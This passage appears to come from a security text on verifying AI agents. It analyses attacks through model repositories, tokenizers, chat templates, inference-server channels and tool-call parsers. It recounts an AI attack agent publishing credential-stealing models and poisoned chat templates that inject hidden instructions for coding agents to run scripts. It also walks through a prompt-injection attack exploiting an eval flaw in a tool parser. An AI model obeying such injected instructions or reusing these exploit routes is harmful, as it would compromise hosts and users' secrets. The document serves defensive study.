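Siddiq and colleagues counted repositories with custom loading code on five model hubs. They found 36,697 among the 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face (1.74 percent). The share was 3.20 percent on OpenCSG and 4.65 percent on ModelScope, two smaller general hubs. All 42 repositories on the two specialized hubs, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, used such code.

Repositories with custom code are a small share of those on Hugging Face, but they matter for agents because 64.4 percent of them were for generating text. Publishers added fewer than a hundred per month in late 2022, compared with 4,898 in April 2025. The researchers identified custom code by a tag or by the names of Python files, so some of these repositories may also load without the custom code.

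The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, of which 67,009 could run during loading. A reviewer who traces which files the loader can reach can therefore skip nearly half of them. In code hosted on Hugging Face, Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for risky patterns, flagged 1,557 calls to PyTorch functions that rely on pickle. Custom code can thus invoke the pickle loader even when a repository's main weights are in safetensors.

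Scanners designed for weight files are little help here because they look for harmful instructions inside saved objects, not in ordinary Python source. Siddiq and colleagues ran several, including PickleScan and ModelScan, and none flagged anything in the code that could run during loading. A tool that searched for known malware produced many matches, but more than 80 percent of those on Hugging Face were for a 3D graphics file format. The study doesn't show how many repositories are malicious.

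None of the five hubs offers a full sandbox for custom code. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution before publishing it, and PyTorch Hub asks users to confirm that they trust a repository. Hugging Face scans uploads and displays warnings.

In November 2026, an AI agent published models on Hugging Face that used auto_map to steal passwords. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes the findings of JFrog's researchers. The agent, ARTEX, is designed to attack computer systems and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On 24 November it uploaded llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which looked like a version of Meta's Llama model. The auto_map entries pointed to Python files that would run before Transformers read any weights. Two pickle files contained the same payload, and the chat template contained another attempt to run code.

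The payload collected environment variables, where servers often keep passwords. It also collected access tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of containers, and uploaded both to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that allowed model downloads from Hugging Face might well have allowed this upload too.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The payload published the agent's own OpenAI key, database password and task list. The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories to see how a tokenizer loader would handle them. Five hours after its first upload, it published mistral-7b-utterance, which had no weights and triggered no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no stolen data from any real victim and could not identify the person directing the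 agent.

This payload only read secrets, but the same route could have delivered code that changed d.

### Tokenizers

A tokenizer divides text into pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number. It might split "unlocking" into "un", "lock" and "ing" and look up each piece's number in its vocabulary.

The tokenizer reads two kinds of untrusted input: the publisher's files at startup and a prompt at every call. The files contain the vocabulary, the rules for combining pieces and often patterns for splitting text.

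Some vocabulary files have contained code. Earlier versions of the Transformers library loaded the vocabulary of Transformer-XL, an older language model, with Python's pickle loader, which can run code stored in the file. The maintainers later deprecated the model because of this risk. An engineer who had converted the weights to safetensors could still have run code from a pickle file by loading the tokenizer.

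llama.cpp has had memory errors with both kinds of input. The flaw with overlong tokens, CVE-2025-49847, required a malicious GGUF file. CVE-2025-52566, by contrast, was in the function that splits text, so an attacker could reach it through a prompt even if the model came from an honest publisher. The function compared the number of tokens it had produced with the size of the caller's buffer, but first converted that number to a signed 32-bit integer. Such an integer can be at most

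2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647.

A count of more than two billion tokens became negative, and therefore smaller than any buffer, so the check passed and the function copied every token, writing far past the buffer's end. An attacker would have needed a prompt that long, which a limit on request length would normally prevent. Build b5721 fixed the flaw.

A malicious vocabulary can do some harm even if the tokenizer has no flaws. If it swaps the numbers for "yes" and "no", the model's answers change, and havoc covers that. But the model also uses each token's number to select a row of its first array. If the vocabulary has 50,000 entries and the array only 40,000 rows, token 45,000 refers to memory outside the array. A kernel that doesn't check the index will read whatever is there. This can't change d, because it is only a read, but it may crash the program or feed other data into the calculation.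 The engineer can rule out such reads before deployment by comparing the highest token number with the number of rows.

The proof requires the tokenizer to meet the same kind of condition as a weight parser. Whatever its files and input text contain, it must either fail or return a list of numbers, and change nothing else. Tests with random prompts are especially useful because attackers can try new text at every call, whereas the files stay the same after startup.

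### Chat templates that run code

A chat template is a program in Jinja, a language that Python developers also use to generate web pages. It receives the conversation as a list of messages, each with some text and a role, such as "user" or "assistant". A typical template loops over the messages, writes a marker for each role followed by the text, and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. It may use conditions, for example to list the available tools if there are any. A GGUF file stores the template in its metadata, while a repository with safetensors weights usually has it in tokenizer_config.json or a separate file.

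Every model family uses its own markers, so publishers have a good reason to supply a chat template. But templates are dangerous because Jinja, in its ordinary mode, lets them read the attributes of Python objects and call their methods. From a simple string, a template can reach the string's class, then other classes in the process, and eventually a function that runs commands.

CVE-2024-34359 was a flaw of this kind in llama-cpp-python, a library for using llama.cpp from Python. The library rendered the GGUF file's chat template with ordinary Jinja, so a malicious template could run any code on the host. This was possible even if the weights were genuine, and even though GGUF has no instruction for calling a function. Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw by using Jinja's sandbox, which blocks access to internal attributes.

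For the example agent, this flaw would have been as damaging as a malicious pickle. llama-cpp-python runs the model in the program that imports it, so the template's code would have had direct access to d. That code would also have run later than a pickle's, because the library rendered the template when it prepared a prompt, inside the verified loop. Checking the program's state after loading would therefore not have revealed anything.

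A template flaw also helped attackers break into Hugging Face in July 2026. They ran code on one of the company's machines by uploading a malicious dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset used both a custom Python loader and a template hidden in a configuration file. The attackers used an autonomous agent framework to collect passwords and enter several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence that they had altered public models.

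Transformers renders chat templates in Jinja's sandbox, which would have blocked the template in the ARTEX agent's first model, but inference servers that use ordinary Jinja would not have. The sandbox has also had flaws. CVE-2025-27516, fixed in Jinja 3.1.6, let a template use one of Jinja's filters to escape the sandbox and run Python code. A proof that relies on the sandbox has to include Jinja in the trusted computing base.

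llama.cpp and similar programs have a template engine written in C++. There is no Python behind it, so the usual escape routes do not exist, but a bug in the engine could corrupt memory as a bug in the GGUF parser can.

Whichever engine the agent uses, it has to satisfy this condition:

for every template t and list of messages m, render(t, m) either fails or returns a text, and it changes nothing else, including m.

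The last two words are there because a template may receive the agent's actual list of messages, not a copy. Jinja has two sandboxes, and the less strict one lets a template add items to a list it receives. Suppose a different agent has a guard that permits a deletion only if the conversation contains the user's approval. A template could add a false approval to the list, and the guard would accept it. The model call would then have changed a variable other than r, even though no code escaped from the sandbox. Transformers uses the stricter sandbox, which prevents templates from changing lists and dictionaries. Passing a copy of the messages to the renderer also solves the problem.

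### Templates that change the model's answer

A chat template can do harm by adding text to the prompt, without escaping its engine. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that Malspark, a security project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. On 26 November 2026 the scan found five malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads by the following day. The "victims" in the title are downloads, and Düzgün notes that one person may download a model several times.

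Three of the models came from an account called timdedid. Their chat template checked the user's message for the phrase "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). When the phrase appeared, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. The user never saw this instruction. The attack targeted coding agents that can run shell commands.

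The other two models came from an account called Mir2k. Their template instructed them to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language, so that users might copy and run it.

In all five models, the template engine behaved correctly. It took in messages and returned text, and the model then produced a harmful answer. In the proof, that answer is one possible value of r, which havoc already covers. The example agent's guard still refuses any write outside /srv/agent/out. It would let the agent write a file containing the PowerShell line to that directory, but the property would still hold.

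A coding agent that runs whatever command the model returns has no such protection. But the verifier would have rejected this agent even with an untampered template, because its developers could not have shown that no possible command writes outside the directory. CVE-2024-34359 is more dangerous to a verified agent because it lets a template change the program's state after the verifier has accepted the program.

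The proof covers only the property the engineer wrote down. If a person reads an answer from one of the Mir2k models and runs a command it contains, the guard has not failed, because that happens outside the program. The same is true if another program on the machine automatically runs scripts it finds in /srv/agent/out. To exclude such outcomes, the engineer has to state a stronger property, perhaps about the contents of files, and give the guard a way to enforce it.

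Both Mir2k files also contained a program called ollie, which lets an attacker control a Windows computer remotely. The attacker had added it after the last array. A GGUF loader reads only the parts of the file that the header describes, so it skipped the program and the model worked normally. In one file, half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for.

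The program was inert because neither llama.cpp nor the template executed it. The PowerShell line read the hidden bytes from the model file, decompressed them if necessary and ran the resulting program. The attacker didn't add the template instruction to print this line until 26 November, after many people had already downloaded the models. Their copies contain the malware but not the instruction.

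Loading either file therefore satisfies the frame condition. The hidden program could run only if a user or an unguarded agent acted on the model's answer, but there is no reason to keep it. The header determines where the last array ends, so an engineer can compare that position with the file's length and remove anything beyond it. Düzgün's open-source tool, gguf-radar, does this without changing the weights.

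## Requests and internal messages in the inference server

The inference server reads data from outside sources even after an engineer has checked every file in a model's repository. Requests carry text, images and video that the agent collected from elsewhere, and the server's processes exchange messages that someone else on the network may be able to forge. The server handles most of this data on every call, inside the verified loop.

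Like a malicious weight file, an attack on the server threatens the guard's property only if the server is not fully isolated from the agent.

### The processes in an inference server

vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes three main kinds of process:

- An API server accepts requests over HTTP, turns text into tokens, loads images and video, and sends back the answers.
- An engine core runs the scheduler, which decides what to compute next. It also manages the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already read.
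- A worker loads the weights onto one graphics processor and does the arithmetic there.

The API servers and engine cores exchange messages through ZeroMQ (ZMQ), a messaging library. A typical server with four graphics processors has six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers. A server with eight graphics processors, divided among four copies of the model, has 17 processes, including one that balances the load. Each of its four API servers connects to each of its four engine cores, which makes 16 connections. Add-ons such as LMCache, which lets several workers share cached results, open more.

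False data in these messages, such as altered cached results, changes only the model's answer, which havoc covers. A message is dangerous if it changes something else when a process receives it.

An agent that imports vLLM as a Python library has no request port to attack, but it decodes images and video in the process that holds d.

### What an attacker has to reach

A severity score does not show whether the agent's own traffic can trigger a flaw. CVE-2026-22778, in vLLM's handling of video, and CVE-2026-105192, in LMCache, both score 9.8 under CVSS 3.1, with the same rating on every component. A web page that the agent reads could trigger the vLLM flaw, but an attacker can exploit the flaw in LMCache only by connecting to one of its internal ports.

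It is more useful to sort flaws by what the attacker must be able to reach:

| What the attacker reaches | What the attacker controls | Who might be able to do this |
|---|---|---|
| Content that the agent forwards | Text, images, video and links inside an otherwise normal request | Anyone whose web page or document the agent reads |
| The request port | Every field of a request, and the choice of endpoint (the address on the server that handles it) | Anyone who can connect to the server |
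| An internal channel | Messages that the server expects from its own processes | Anyone who can connect to the internal network, or run code on one of its machines |

### A video that takes over the server

CVE-2026-22778 combines a memory error with an information leak. NVD lists vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1 as affected. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), which carries the advisory's text, adds that servers without a video model are not affected.

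The memory error was in a decoder for JPEG2000, an image format that some videos use for their frames. vLLM used this decoder through two media libraries, OpenCV and FFmpeg. A decoded frame has a large array for brightness and smaller ones for color. According to Orca Security, a cloud security company, a malicious file could make the decoder write the brightness data into a color array. For a frame of 150 by 64 pixels, the brightness data takes 9,600 bytes and the color array holds 2,400, so the decoder wrote 7,200 bytes past the array's end.

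Those bytes could replace a function pointer, a stored address that the program later jumps to. The attacker could then make the server call a function that runs commands, but would need to know that function's address. Operating systems make the address hard to guess by placing a program's code and data at random locations each time it starts, and a wrong guess will usually crash the server.

The information leak removed most of this protection. When vLLM received an invalid image, its image library produced an error message containing the memory address of the object that held the image. vLLM returned the message to the client. The code that the attacker needed lay at a roughly known distance from that address, so the number of possibilities fell from about 4 billion to about 8. In bits, this is a fall from

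log₂(4,294,967,296) = 32 to log₂(8) = 3.

The message therefore revealed 29 of the 32 bits. Suppose the server restarts after each crash with a new random layout, and the attacker can obtain a new leak and make one attempt a minute. With N equally likely possibilities, the attack takes N attempts on average, so it would take eight minutes with the leak and about 8,200 years without it.

If an operator closes the server's port to everyone except the agent, outsiders can no longer send requests, but their content still reaches the server inside the agent's requests. If the agent forwards video from a web page, the page's author chooses the bytes that the decoder reads. If the agent forwards only a link, vLLM downloads the video itself. Checking the file beforehand is of little use in that case, because the website can return a different file to vLLM.

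The attack is harder through an agent than through an open port because the error message goes to the agent, not to the page's author. The agent would have to pass the address on to the author, which could happen if the agent shows error messages to the model and then opens URLs that the model chooses.

The decoder writes past the end of the array even if the attacker doesn't have the leaked address. The attacker then has a one in 4 billion chance of guessing the address, but some of the overwritten data may affect the server even if the guess is wrong. Random addresses make a takeover less likely, but they do not establish the frame condition.

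Version 0.14.1 stopped the attack but not all of the leak. The developers had applied a filter that removes addresses from error messages in four places. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) reports that six days after writing the filter, they added an interface compatible with Anthropic's API that returned error messages unfiltered. A speech interface also returned them unfiltered. OSV lists every version up to 0.23.0 as affected and links to a later fix.

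This remaining leak has a severity score of only 5.3, because a leaked address changes nothing by itself, though it would matter if someone found another memory error in a decoder. Kai Aizen, who reported the leak, suggested sending every outgoing error through one filter, so that developers could not forget to filter errors from a new interface.

### Links that reach internal services

A media link can change something besides r without any memory error. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) describes how such a link could direct vLLM to databases, internal APIs and other model servers. These services often have no authentication because their operators do not expect outsiders to reach them.

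Suppose the operator's network has a file service that saves a document whenever someone opens a certain address. A web page presents that address as an image, and the agent forwards the link to vLLM, which opens it. The service writes a file outside /srv/agent/out, and vLLM reports that the image is invalid. The model call has therefore changed the file system without the attacker running any code.

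vLLM's *Security*, the project's security guide, recommends listing the permitted websites with the option --allowed-media-domains. It also suggests turning off redirects, since a permitted site could otherwise send the server on to a forbidden address. A newer version of vLLM's guide applies the same list to links in batch jobs and warns that unrestricted links could reach cloud metadata services, which provide information about a rented machine.

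An agent that reads arbitrary web pages cannot list its sites in advance. It could download the media itself and send the bytes to the server, as long as it refuses internal addresses. It should not decode the media to check it, because a flaw in the decoder would threaten the process that holds d.

### Request fields and debugging endpoints

Exploiting other flaws requires control over a request's fields, not just its content. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes one such flaw in llama-server, the HTTP server that comes with llama.cpp. One field sets how many tokens to discard when the conversation becomes too long. The server did not check that this number was at least zero, and a negative value could make it write outside an array. The record, published in January 2026, lists commit 55d4206c8 and all earlier code as affected and names no fixed build.

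A hostile web page cannot set this field if the agent's program always sets it to a fixed value. The engineer can even prove this, because the code that builds the request belongs to the verified program:

for every request q that the agent sends, q.n_discard ≥ 0.

The proof covers only the agent's requests. If others can reach the port, a proxy in front of the server should reject negative values.

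SGLang, another popular inference server, has a debugging tool that records arrays during a computation, and a client can send it a filter saying which arrays to record. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) reports that SGLang evaluates this filter as Python code, inside restrictions that an attacker can escape. The endpoint that receives the filter has no authentication, but it exists only if the operator has set the variable DUMPER_SERVER_PORT. The flaw affects versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22. The CVE record, dated 16 October 2026, does not name a fixed version, so operators should leave the variable unset.

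The attacker's code runs in the scheduler process the next time the model computes anything. It can therefore run during a harmless request from the agent, some time after the attacker has disconnected. Checking the agent's requests would not reveal the cause.

### Pickled messages between processes

ZMQ's Python library has a function, recv_pyobj, for receiving Python objects from another process. It passes each message to the ordinary pickle loader, so the receiver runs the message as a program, just as it would a pickle weight file.

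In some ways this is worse than the weight-file problem. A weight file arrives once, from a publisher the engineer chose, and the engineer can scan or convert it beforehand, whereas anyone who can connect can send messages throughout the verified loop. Storing the weights in safetensors or using PyTorch's restricted mode doesn't help, because these programs call the pickle module directly.

*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) traces how this mistake spread. Researchers at Oligo Security first noticed it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in several other servers because developers had copied whole files between projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM". The researchers also found thousands of ZMQ sockets open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers.

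| Project | Flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON messages replaced pickle in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | A new engine replaced the vulnerable one as the default in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Messages have carried an authentication code since May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | MessagePack, a binary data format, replaced pickle in June 2025 |

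When Lumelsky wrote in November 2025, Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete. CERT/CC later described two more flaws of this kind in SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, which version 0.5.10 addresses. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) reported the same pattern in another part of SGLang, an optional backup system for models that run across several machines.

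To judge these fixes, one can compare them with what the proof needs:

for every message m that the process accepts, receiving m either fails or returns a value, and changes nothing else.

Llama Stack and Max Server changed how they receive messages, so that no message can contain a function call. TensorRT-LLM instead began accepting only messages with a valid HMAC, a short authentication code computed from the message and a secret key, so the receiver can reject messages from anyone who doesn't have the key. A process that has the key can presumably still run code in the other processes, so every holder of the key stays in the trusted computing base.

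LMCache had the same weakness a year after the ShadowMQ report. Its multiprocess mode runs the cache as a separate server that the model's workers reach through ZMQ. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported on 7 October that JFrog had found a flaw, CVE-2026-105192, in every version from 0.3.9 to 0.5.5. One type of message contained a pickle, and LMCache loaded the pickle, running any code inside it, before checking the message's type.

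By default, LMCache accepts connections only from its own machine. An attacker on another machine could reach it only if the operator had set it to listen on a network address, as LMCache's example Kubernetes configuration did. When LMCache ran inside a single vLLM process, it did not open the port.

No fix existed when JFrog published the flaw, but one appeared within ten days. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), version 0.5.6 replaces pickle with MessagePack and accepts only listed types. Its official containers also run under an ordinary user account, whereas the old ones gave the attacker's code full administrator rights.

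An outsider can get a pickled message to LMDeploy, another inference server, even without being able to connect to an internal port. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes a feature that splits a request's work between several servers. The caller can name the other server, and LMDeploy then connects to it and unpickles what it sends back. A firewall that blocks incoming connections to internal ports does not stop this, because the connection is outgoing. The flaw affects versions from 0.9.2 up to but not including 0.16.0.

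### An unsafe message format without pickle

As with weight files, a program that reads messages can have memory errors even if the message format has no function calls. llama.cpp can spread a model over several machines, each running an RPC server that stores arrays and computes on them at a client's request. The server's messages are binary data that cannot name a Python function.

ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a flaw in builds from b11450 up to but not including b12658. A client can ask the server to copy one array onto another. If the destination array has no elements, the server skips the check that the destination lies inside its buffer but still copies data there. A client can therefore write to memory outside the buffer and may be able to run code.

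The RPC server has a command that returns the memory addresses of its buffers, which clients need for ordinary work, so this attacker does not need a leak like the one in vLLM.

Faisal (2026) notes in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that the flaw affects only machines running the optional RPC server, which has no authentication. The developers released the fix on 24 November, two days before the flaw became public, and nobody had reported an attack. It was the third critical flaw in the component in about five weeks. The project's documentation already called the RPC server "fragile and insecure", so an engineer should not add it to the trusted computing base just because the latest known flaw has a fix.

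### Which routes the usual precautions close

The table covers the case where the agent can still reach the request port and nobody has yet taken over a machine on the internal network.

| Route | Closing ports to outsiders | Requiring a key or password | Turning a feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video that the agent forwards | No effect | No effect, since the agent has the key | Serve a model without video |
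| Links that the agent forwards | No effect | No effect | Refuse links, or list permitted sites |
| Negative values in a request field | Closes it | Closes it to those without the key | Reject them in a proxy |
| SGLang's debugging filter | Closes it | The endpoint doesn't ask for one | Leave DUMPER_SERVER_PORT unset |
| Pickled messages to an internal port | Closes it | Closes it, if the receiver checks before unpickling | Run the cache inside the server's process |
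| LMDeploy's outgoing connection | Only if outsiders can't send requests either | Only if the endpoint enforces it | Block outgoing connections to unlisted machines |
| llama.cpp's RPC server | Closes it | Not built in | Do not run it |

These precautions are often weaker than they appear. vLLM's API key applies only to endpoints whose path begins with /v1. Some other endpoints on the same server, including /invocations, run the model without a key. According to GitLab's advisory, the video attack worked through /invocations without authentication. An operator can put a proxy in front of vLLM that forwards only requests to the endpoints the agent uses.

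A port may also be open even when the settings suggest it is closed. OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv* describes a vLLM component that unpickled messages and was supposed to listen only on a private address. PyTorch ignored that address and listened on every network interface. PyTorch's maintainers called this intentional, so vLLM's developers added a workaround. According to vLLM's security guide, PyTorch can open such a port even when vLLM runs on one machine. The engineer should therefore list the open ports on the running machine and use a firewall to block all but the one the agent needs.

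Closed ports also don't protect internal channels from an attacker who already has code running on the server. Suppose an attacker uses a malicious video to take over vLLM's API server, and an old version of LMCache runs on the same machine. LMCache accepts local connections, so the attacker's code can send it a pickled message. If LMCache has administrator rights, the attacker gains them too. A server that decodes media from strangers therefore needs secure internal channels even if its only open port leads to the agent.

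### Running out of memory

Many flaws in inference servers let an attacker stop the server but do nothing else. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, describes one in vLLM versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x that lets an attacker use up the server's memory through its support for Nemotron-VL, a family of models that read images. Version 0.25.0 fixes it. Faisal mentions a similar flaw in how llama-server handles grammars, the rules that restrict the form of a model's answer. Build b12604 fixes that flaw.

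When memory runs out, the operating system usually ends the server process or refuses it more memory. The example agent then gets no answer and writes nothing, so the guard's safety property still holds.

This depends on how the agent handles a missing answer. Suppose another agent asks a separate guard process for permission to write, and writes anyway if the guard does not reply within a second. If the machine runs short of memory, the operating system might end the guard, and the agent would write without a check. The verifier would detect this if the program's model of the guard allowed for the guard not replying.

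An attacker could also use a crash to force a change of model. Some agents switch to a backup server when the main one stops responding. If the backup runs an older version, or loads a pickle into the agent's process, crashing the main server gives the attacker a way to reach those weaknesses.

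## Parsing the model's output into tool calls

A language model outputs only token numbers, which a parser must turn into tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run one of the agent's functions with particular arguments. If the parser runs any of the model's text as code, the return-value assumption is false.

### From token numbers to r

Suppose the example agent offers the model one tool, write_file, with the arguments path and text. Each answer goes through five steps:

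1. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler uses the scores to pick one. This repeats until the answer is complete, which gives a list of token numbers.
2. The tokenizer turns the numbers back into text.
3. A reasoning parser separates the model's working notes from its reply. Many models put markers around the notes.
4. A tool parser finds the part of the reply that contains a tool call and extracts the function's name and arguments.
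5. The agent decodes the arguments, usually from JSON, and stores the path and the text in r.

When an agent uses vLLM over a network, the server normally does everything except handle the tool call. The client is responsible for that, according to the *Tool Calling* page of vLLM's documentation. The page's sample program decodes the arguments and passes them to the named function without checking their values.

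Model families format tool calls differently, so a server needs many parsers. One version of vLLM's source code lists 21 tool parsers. Operators can add others as plugins, which are Python files that run with all the privileges of the server process.

The parser for DeepSeek-V3.1 in that version uses a search pattern to find the name and arguments between markers. It leaves the arguments as an undecoded string. If an error occurs, it logs the error and returns the whole answer as ordinary text. The pattern matches as much text as it can, so if the model writes two calls on one line, the parser returns a single call with a garbled name and the second call's arguments.

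### Where to place the havoc

The proof of the example agent places the havoc on r, after all five steps, so it does not cover the parsers. Moon and Varshney also place the havoc after parsing. Their havoc ranges over a type called Action, which lists everything the agent can do, and they trust the output parser "only to supply elements of Action". A separate assumption, effect exclusivity, requires every external effect available to the agent to pass through the verified interface. The parser therefore has to return a value of type Action and have no other effect.

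An engineer can instead place the havoc on the token numbers, which makes the parsers part of the verified program:

```
repeat forever:
    havoc t                       (any list of token numbers)
    x := detokenize(t)
    r := parse(x)                 (both parsers and the JSON decoder)
    if r is a write and under(r.path, d):
        assert under(r.path, d₀)
        write r.text to r.path
```

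Working backwards from the assertion, the program now needs this before the havoc:

for every t, after detokenize and parse have run on t, if r is a write and under(r.path, d), then under(r.path, d₀).

As before, this follows from d = d₀ as long as neither function changes d. The verifier has the functions' code, so it can now check that condition. The detokenizer also reads a vocabulary that the model's publisher chose, so the proof has to hold for every vocabulary as well.

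For this proof, the parser only has to return a value of the right type, or an error, for every string and change nothing else. It does not have to find the right path, because the guard checks whatever path it returns. A stronger property, such as "the agent writes only text that the model put in a write_file call", would require the parser to interpret every string correctly. The DeepSeek parser's mistake with two calls shows how easily a parser can fail to do this.

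Tool-call parsing can fail on strings that a developer might not expect. Some models write tool calls as Python function calls instead of JSON, and vLLM reads these with Python's own parser, which builds a syntax tree without running the code. That parser fails if a quoted argument contains a line break or if the text contains a zero byte anywhere. vLLM has a function that escapes these characters inside quoted arguments before parsing.

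There are also two positions between the token numbers and r:

| Havoc on | Code inside the proof | Code to trust or confine |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | Detokenizer, both parsers, JSON decoder, guard | Model and sampler |
| Text | Both parsers, JSON decoder, guard | Model, sampler, detokenizer |
| The server's reply | JSON decoder, guard | Everything on the server |
| r | Guard | Everything on the server, JSON decoder |

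### Tool-call arguments that ran as Python

CVE-2025-9141 is a flaw in vLLM's parser for Qwen3 Coder, a family of programming models from Alibaba. Qwen3 Coder writes each argument as plain text between tags, so the parser must determine whether "5" is a number or a string. To do this, it looks up the type that the agent's developer declared in the tool's definition. According to *CVE-2025-9141*, an analysis by the security company Miggo, the flaw arose when the declared type was not a standard one and the text was not valid JSON. The parser then passed the text to eval, a Python function that runs an expression as code.

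OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) reproduces the project's advisory, GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw, which gives three conditions for the flaw:

- The operator has enabled tool calling with --enable-auto-tool-choice.
- The operator has selected this parser with --tool-call-parser qwen3_coder.
- The tool's definition gives no type for the argument, or gives one that the parser does not recognize.

The flaw affects versions from 0.10.0 until the fix in 0.10.1.1 and has a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8. The advisory dates from 21 August 2025, according to the copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center (*GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW*, 2025).

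Suppose the example agent imports an affected version of vLLM as a library, with tool calling and this parser switched on, and the definition of write_file omits the type of text. An attack could go as follows:

1. Hidden instructions on a web page lead the model to write a call with the path /srv/shared/report.txt and a Python expression as the text.
2. The parser evaluates the expression, which calls a function that sets d to "/" and then produces a page of sales totals.
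3. The parser returns the path and the sales totals, and the agent stores them in r.
4. The guard finds that the path lies under "/" and permits the write.

The havoc rule covers every state of the form s[r := v], where s is the state before the model call. The attack instead leaves the agent in the state

s[d := "/", r := v].

No value of v makes these two states equal, because d still equals d₀ in every state of the form s[r := v]. The phrase "for every value v" covers whatever r might contain after the call, but the parser changed d before r received its value, and the expression that caused the change does not appear in r.

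Applying the havoc to the model's output text would have required the verifier to check the parser, including its call to eval. Like the unrestricted pickle loader, eval may change anything the process can write, so the proof would have failed and exposed the flaw.

On a fully isolated server, the expression could affect the agent only through the server's answers, which havoc already covers.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw "important" rather than critical because an attacker needs valid login credentials. That requirement offers less protection when an agent uses its own credentials to send text from web pages to the model. An attacker who writes one of those pages only needs to get the model to produce a tool-call argument that exploits the flaw.

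A parser can convert Python-style values without running them. Hugging Face's *qwen3coder_tool_parser.py*, a copy of the parser in the zen-coder model repository, tries to read a value as JSON and then with Python's literal_eval, which accepts constants such as numbers, strings and lists but cannot call a function named in the text. However, an operator who loads this copy as a plugin is running a Python file that came with a model.

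### Misread markers and other wrong values

Many parser bugs only produce a wrong value. For example, vLLM's parser for the MiniMax M3 model treats the first opening marker in an answer as the start of the model's reasoning, even if the model is only quoting it. The parser then treats everything up to the closing marker, or to the end of the answer if there is none, as reasoning.

Suppose a user asks the example agent to write a note about MiniMax M3's output format. The model calls write_file with text that quotes the opening marker. The reasoning parser cuts the answer at that point, so the tool parser receives only the beginning of the call. The agent gets a broken call, or none, and the user may lose the note. But d has not changed, so the call has either taken s to s[r := v] with the wrong v or returned nothing, and the proof covers both outcomes.

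The marker has its own token number, but a model can also spell it out in smaller tokens that produce the same text. In one version of vLLM, the parser looks for the token number when the answer is streamed piece by piece, and for the text when the answer is returned whole. The same answer could therefore produce different results depending on whether the client requested streaming. Separate functions handle the two cases, so a proof about one would not cover the other. In another version, the parser looks for the text in both cases.

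vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of debugging the Kimi K2 model, describes the opposite mistake. vLLM sometimes failed to recognize a correctly written tool call because its parser was too strict about the call's ID.

A wrong value can still cause harm that the engineer's property doesn't rule out. In the zen-coder copy, if an argument should be true or false and the model writes anything else, the parser logs a warning and returns false. If the model writes "yes" for an argument called dry_run, the tool would then make real changes instead of simulating them. The guard still confines writes to /srv/agent/out, because the proof covers the case where the argument is false.

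### What constrained decoding guarantees

Constrained decoding limits which tokens the sampler can choose. The developer supplies a schema that describes the permitted fields and their types. Before sampling each token, the server rules out any that could not continue an answer that fits the schema.

vLLM does this for tool arguments only under certain settings:

| Setting of tool_choice | Does the schema constrain the arguments? |
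|---|---|
| A named function | Yes |
| required | Yes |
| auto | Only if at least one tool has strict set to true, the parser supports it and the operator has not switched it off |

In other cases under auto, the model generates text without constraints and vLLM extracts the calls from it, so the arguments may be malformed or have the wrong type.

When a request names the function to call, vLLM guarantees, according to its documentation, "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". A schema that requires only a string accepts the path /etc/passwd. Some schemas can require the path to begin with /srv/agent/out/, but /srv/agent/out/../../../etc/passwd meets that requirement and leads to the same file. A limit on the answer's length can also cut off the JSON before it is complete.

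Constrained decoding would not have reliably prevented exploitation of CVE-2025-9141 either. Exploiting the flaw required an argument with no recognized type, and a schema that omits an argument's type lets the model write almost anything as its value.

Enforcing a schema on the model's output makes an honest server's tool calls more reliable, but it does not reduce the number of values that the proof must cover, because the server enforces the schema and an attacker who controls the server can ignore it. An engineer could assume in the proof that the output matches the schema only by adding the server to the trusted computing base.

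### Checking types and ranges in the verified program

When the havoc is on r, "every value v" means every value of r's declared type. The verifier assumes that the external code returns such a value, but Python does not enforce this when the program runs.

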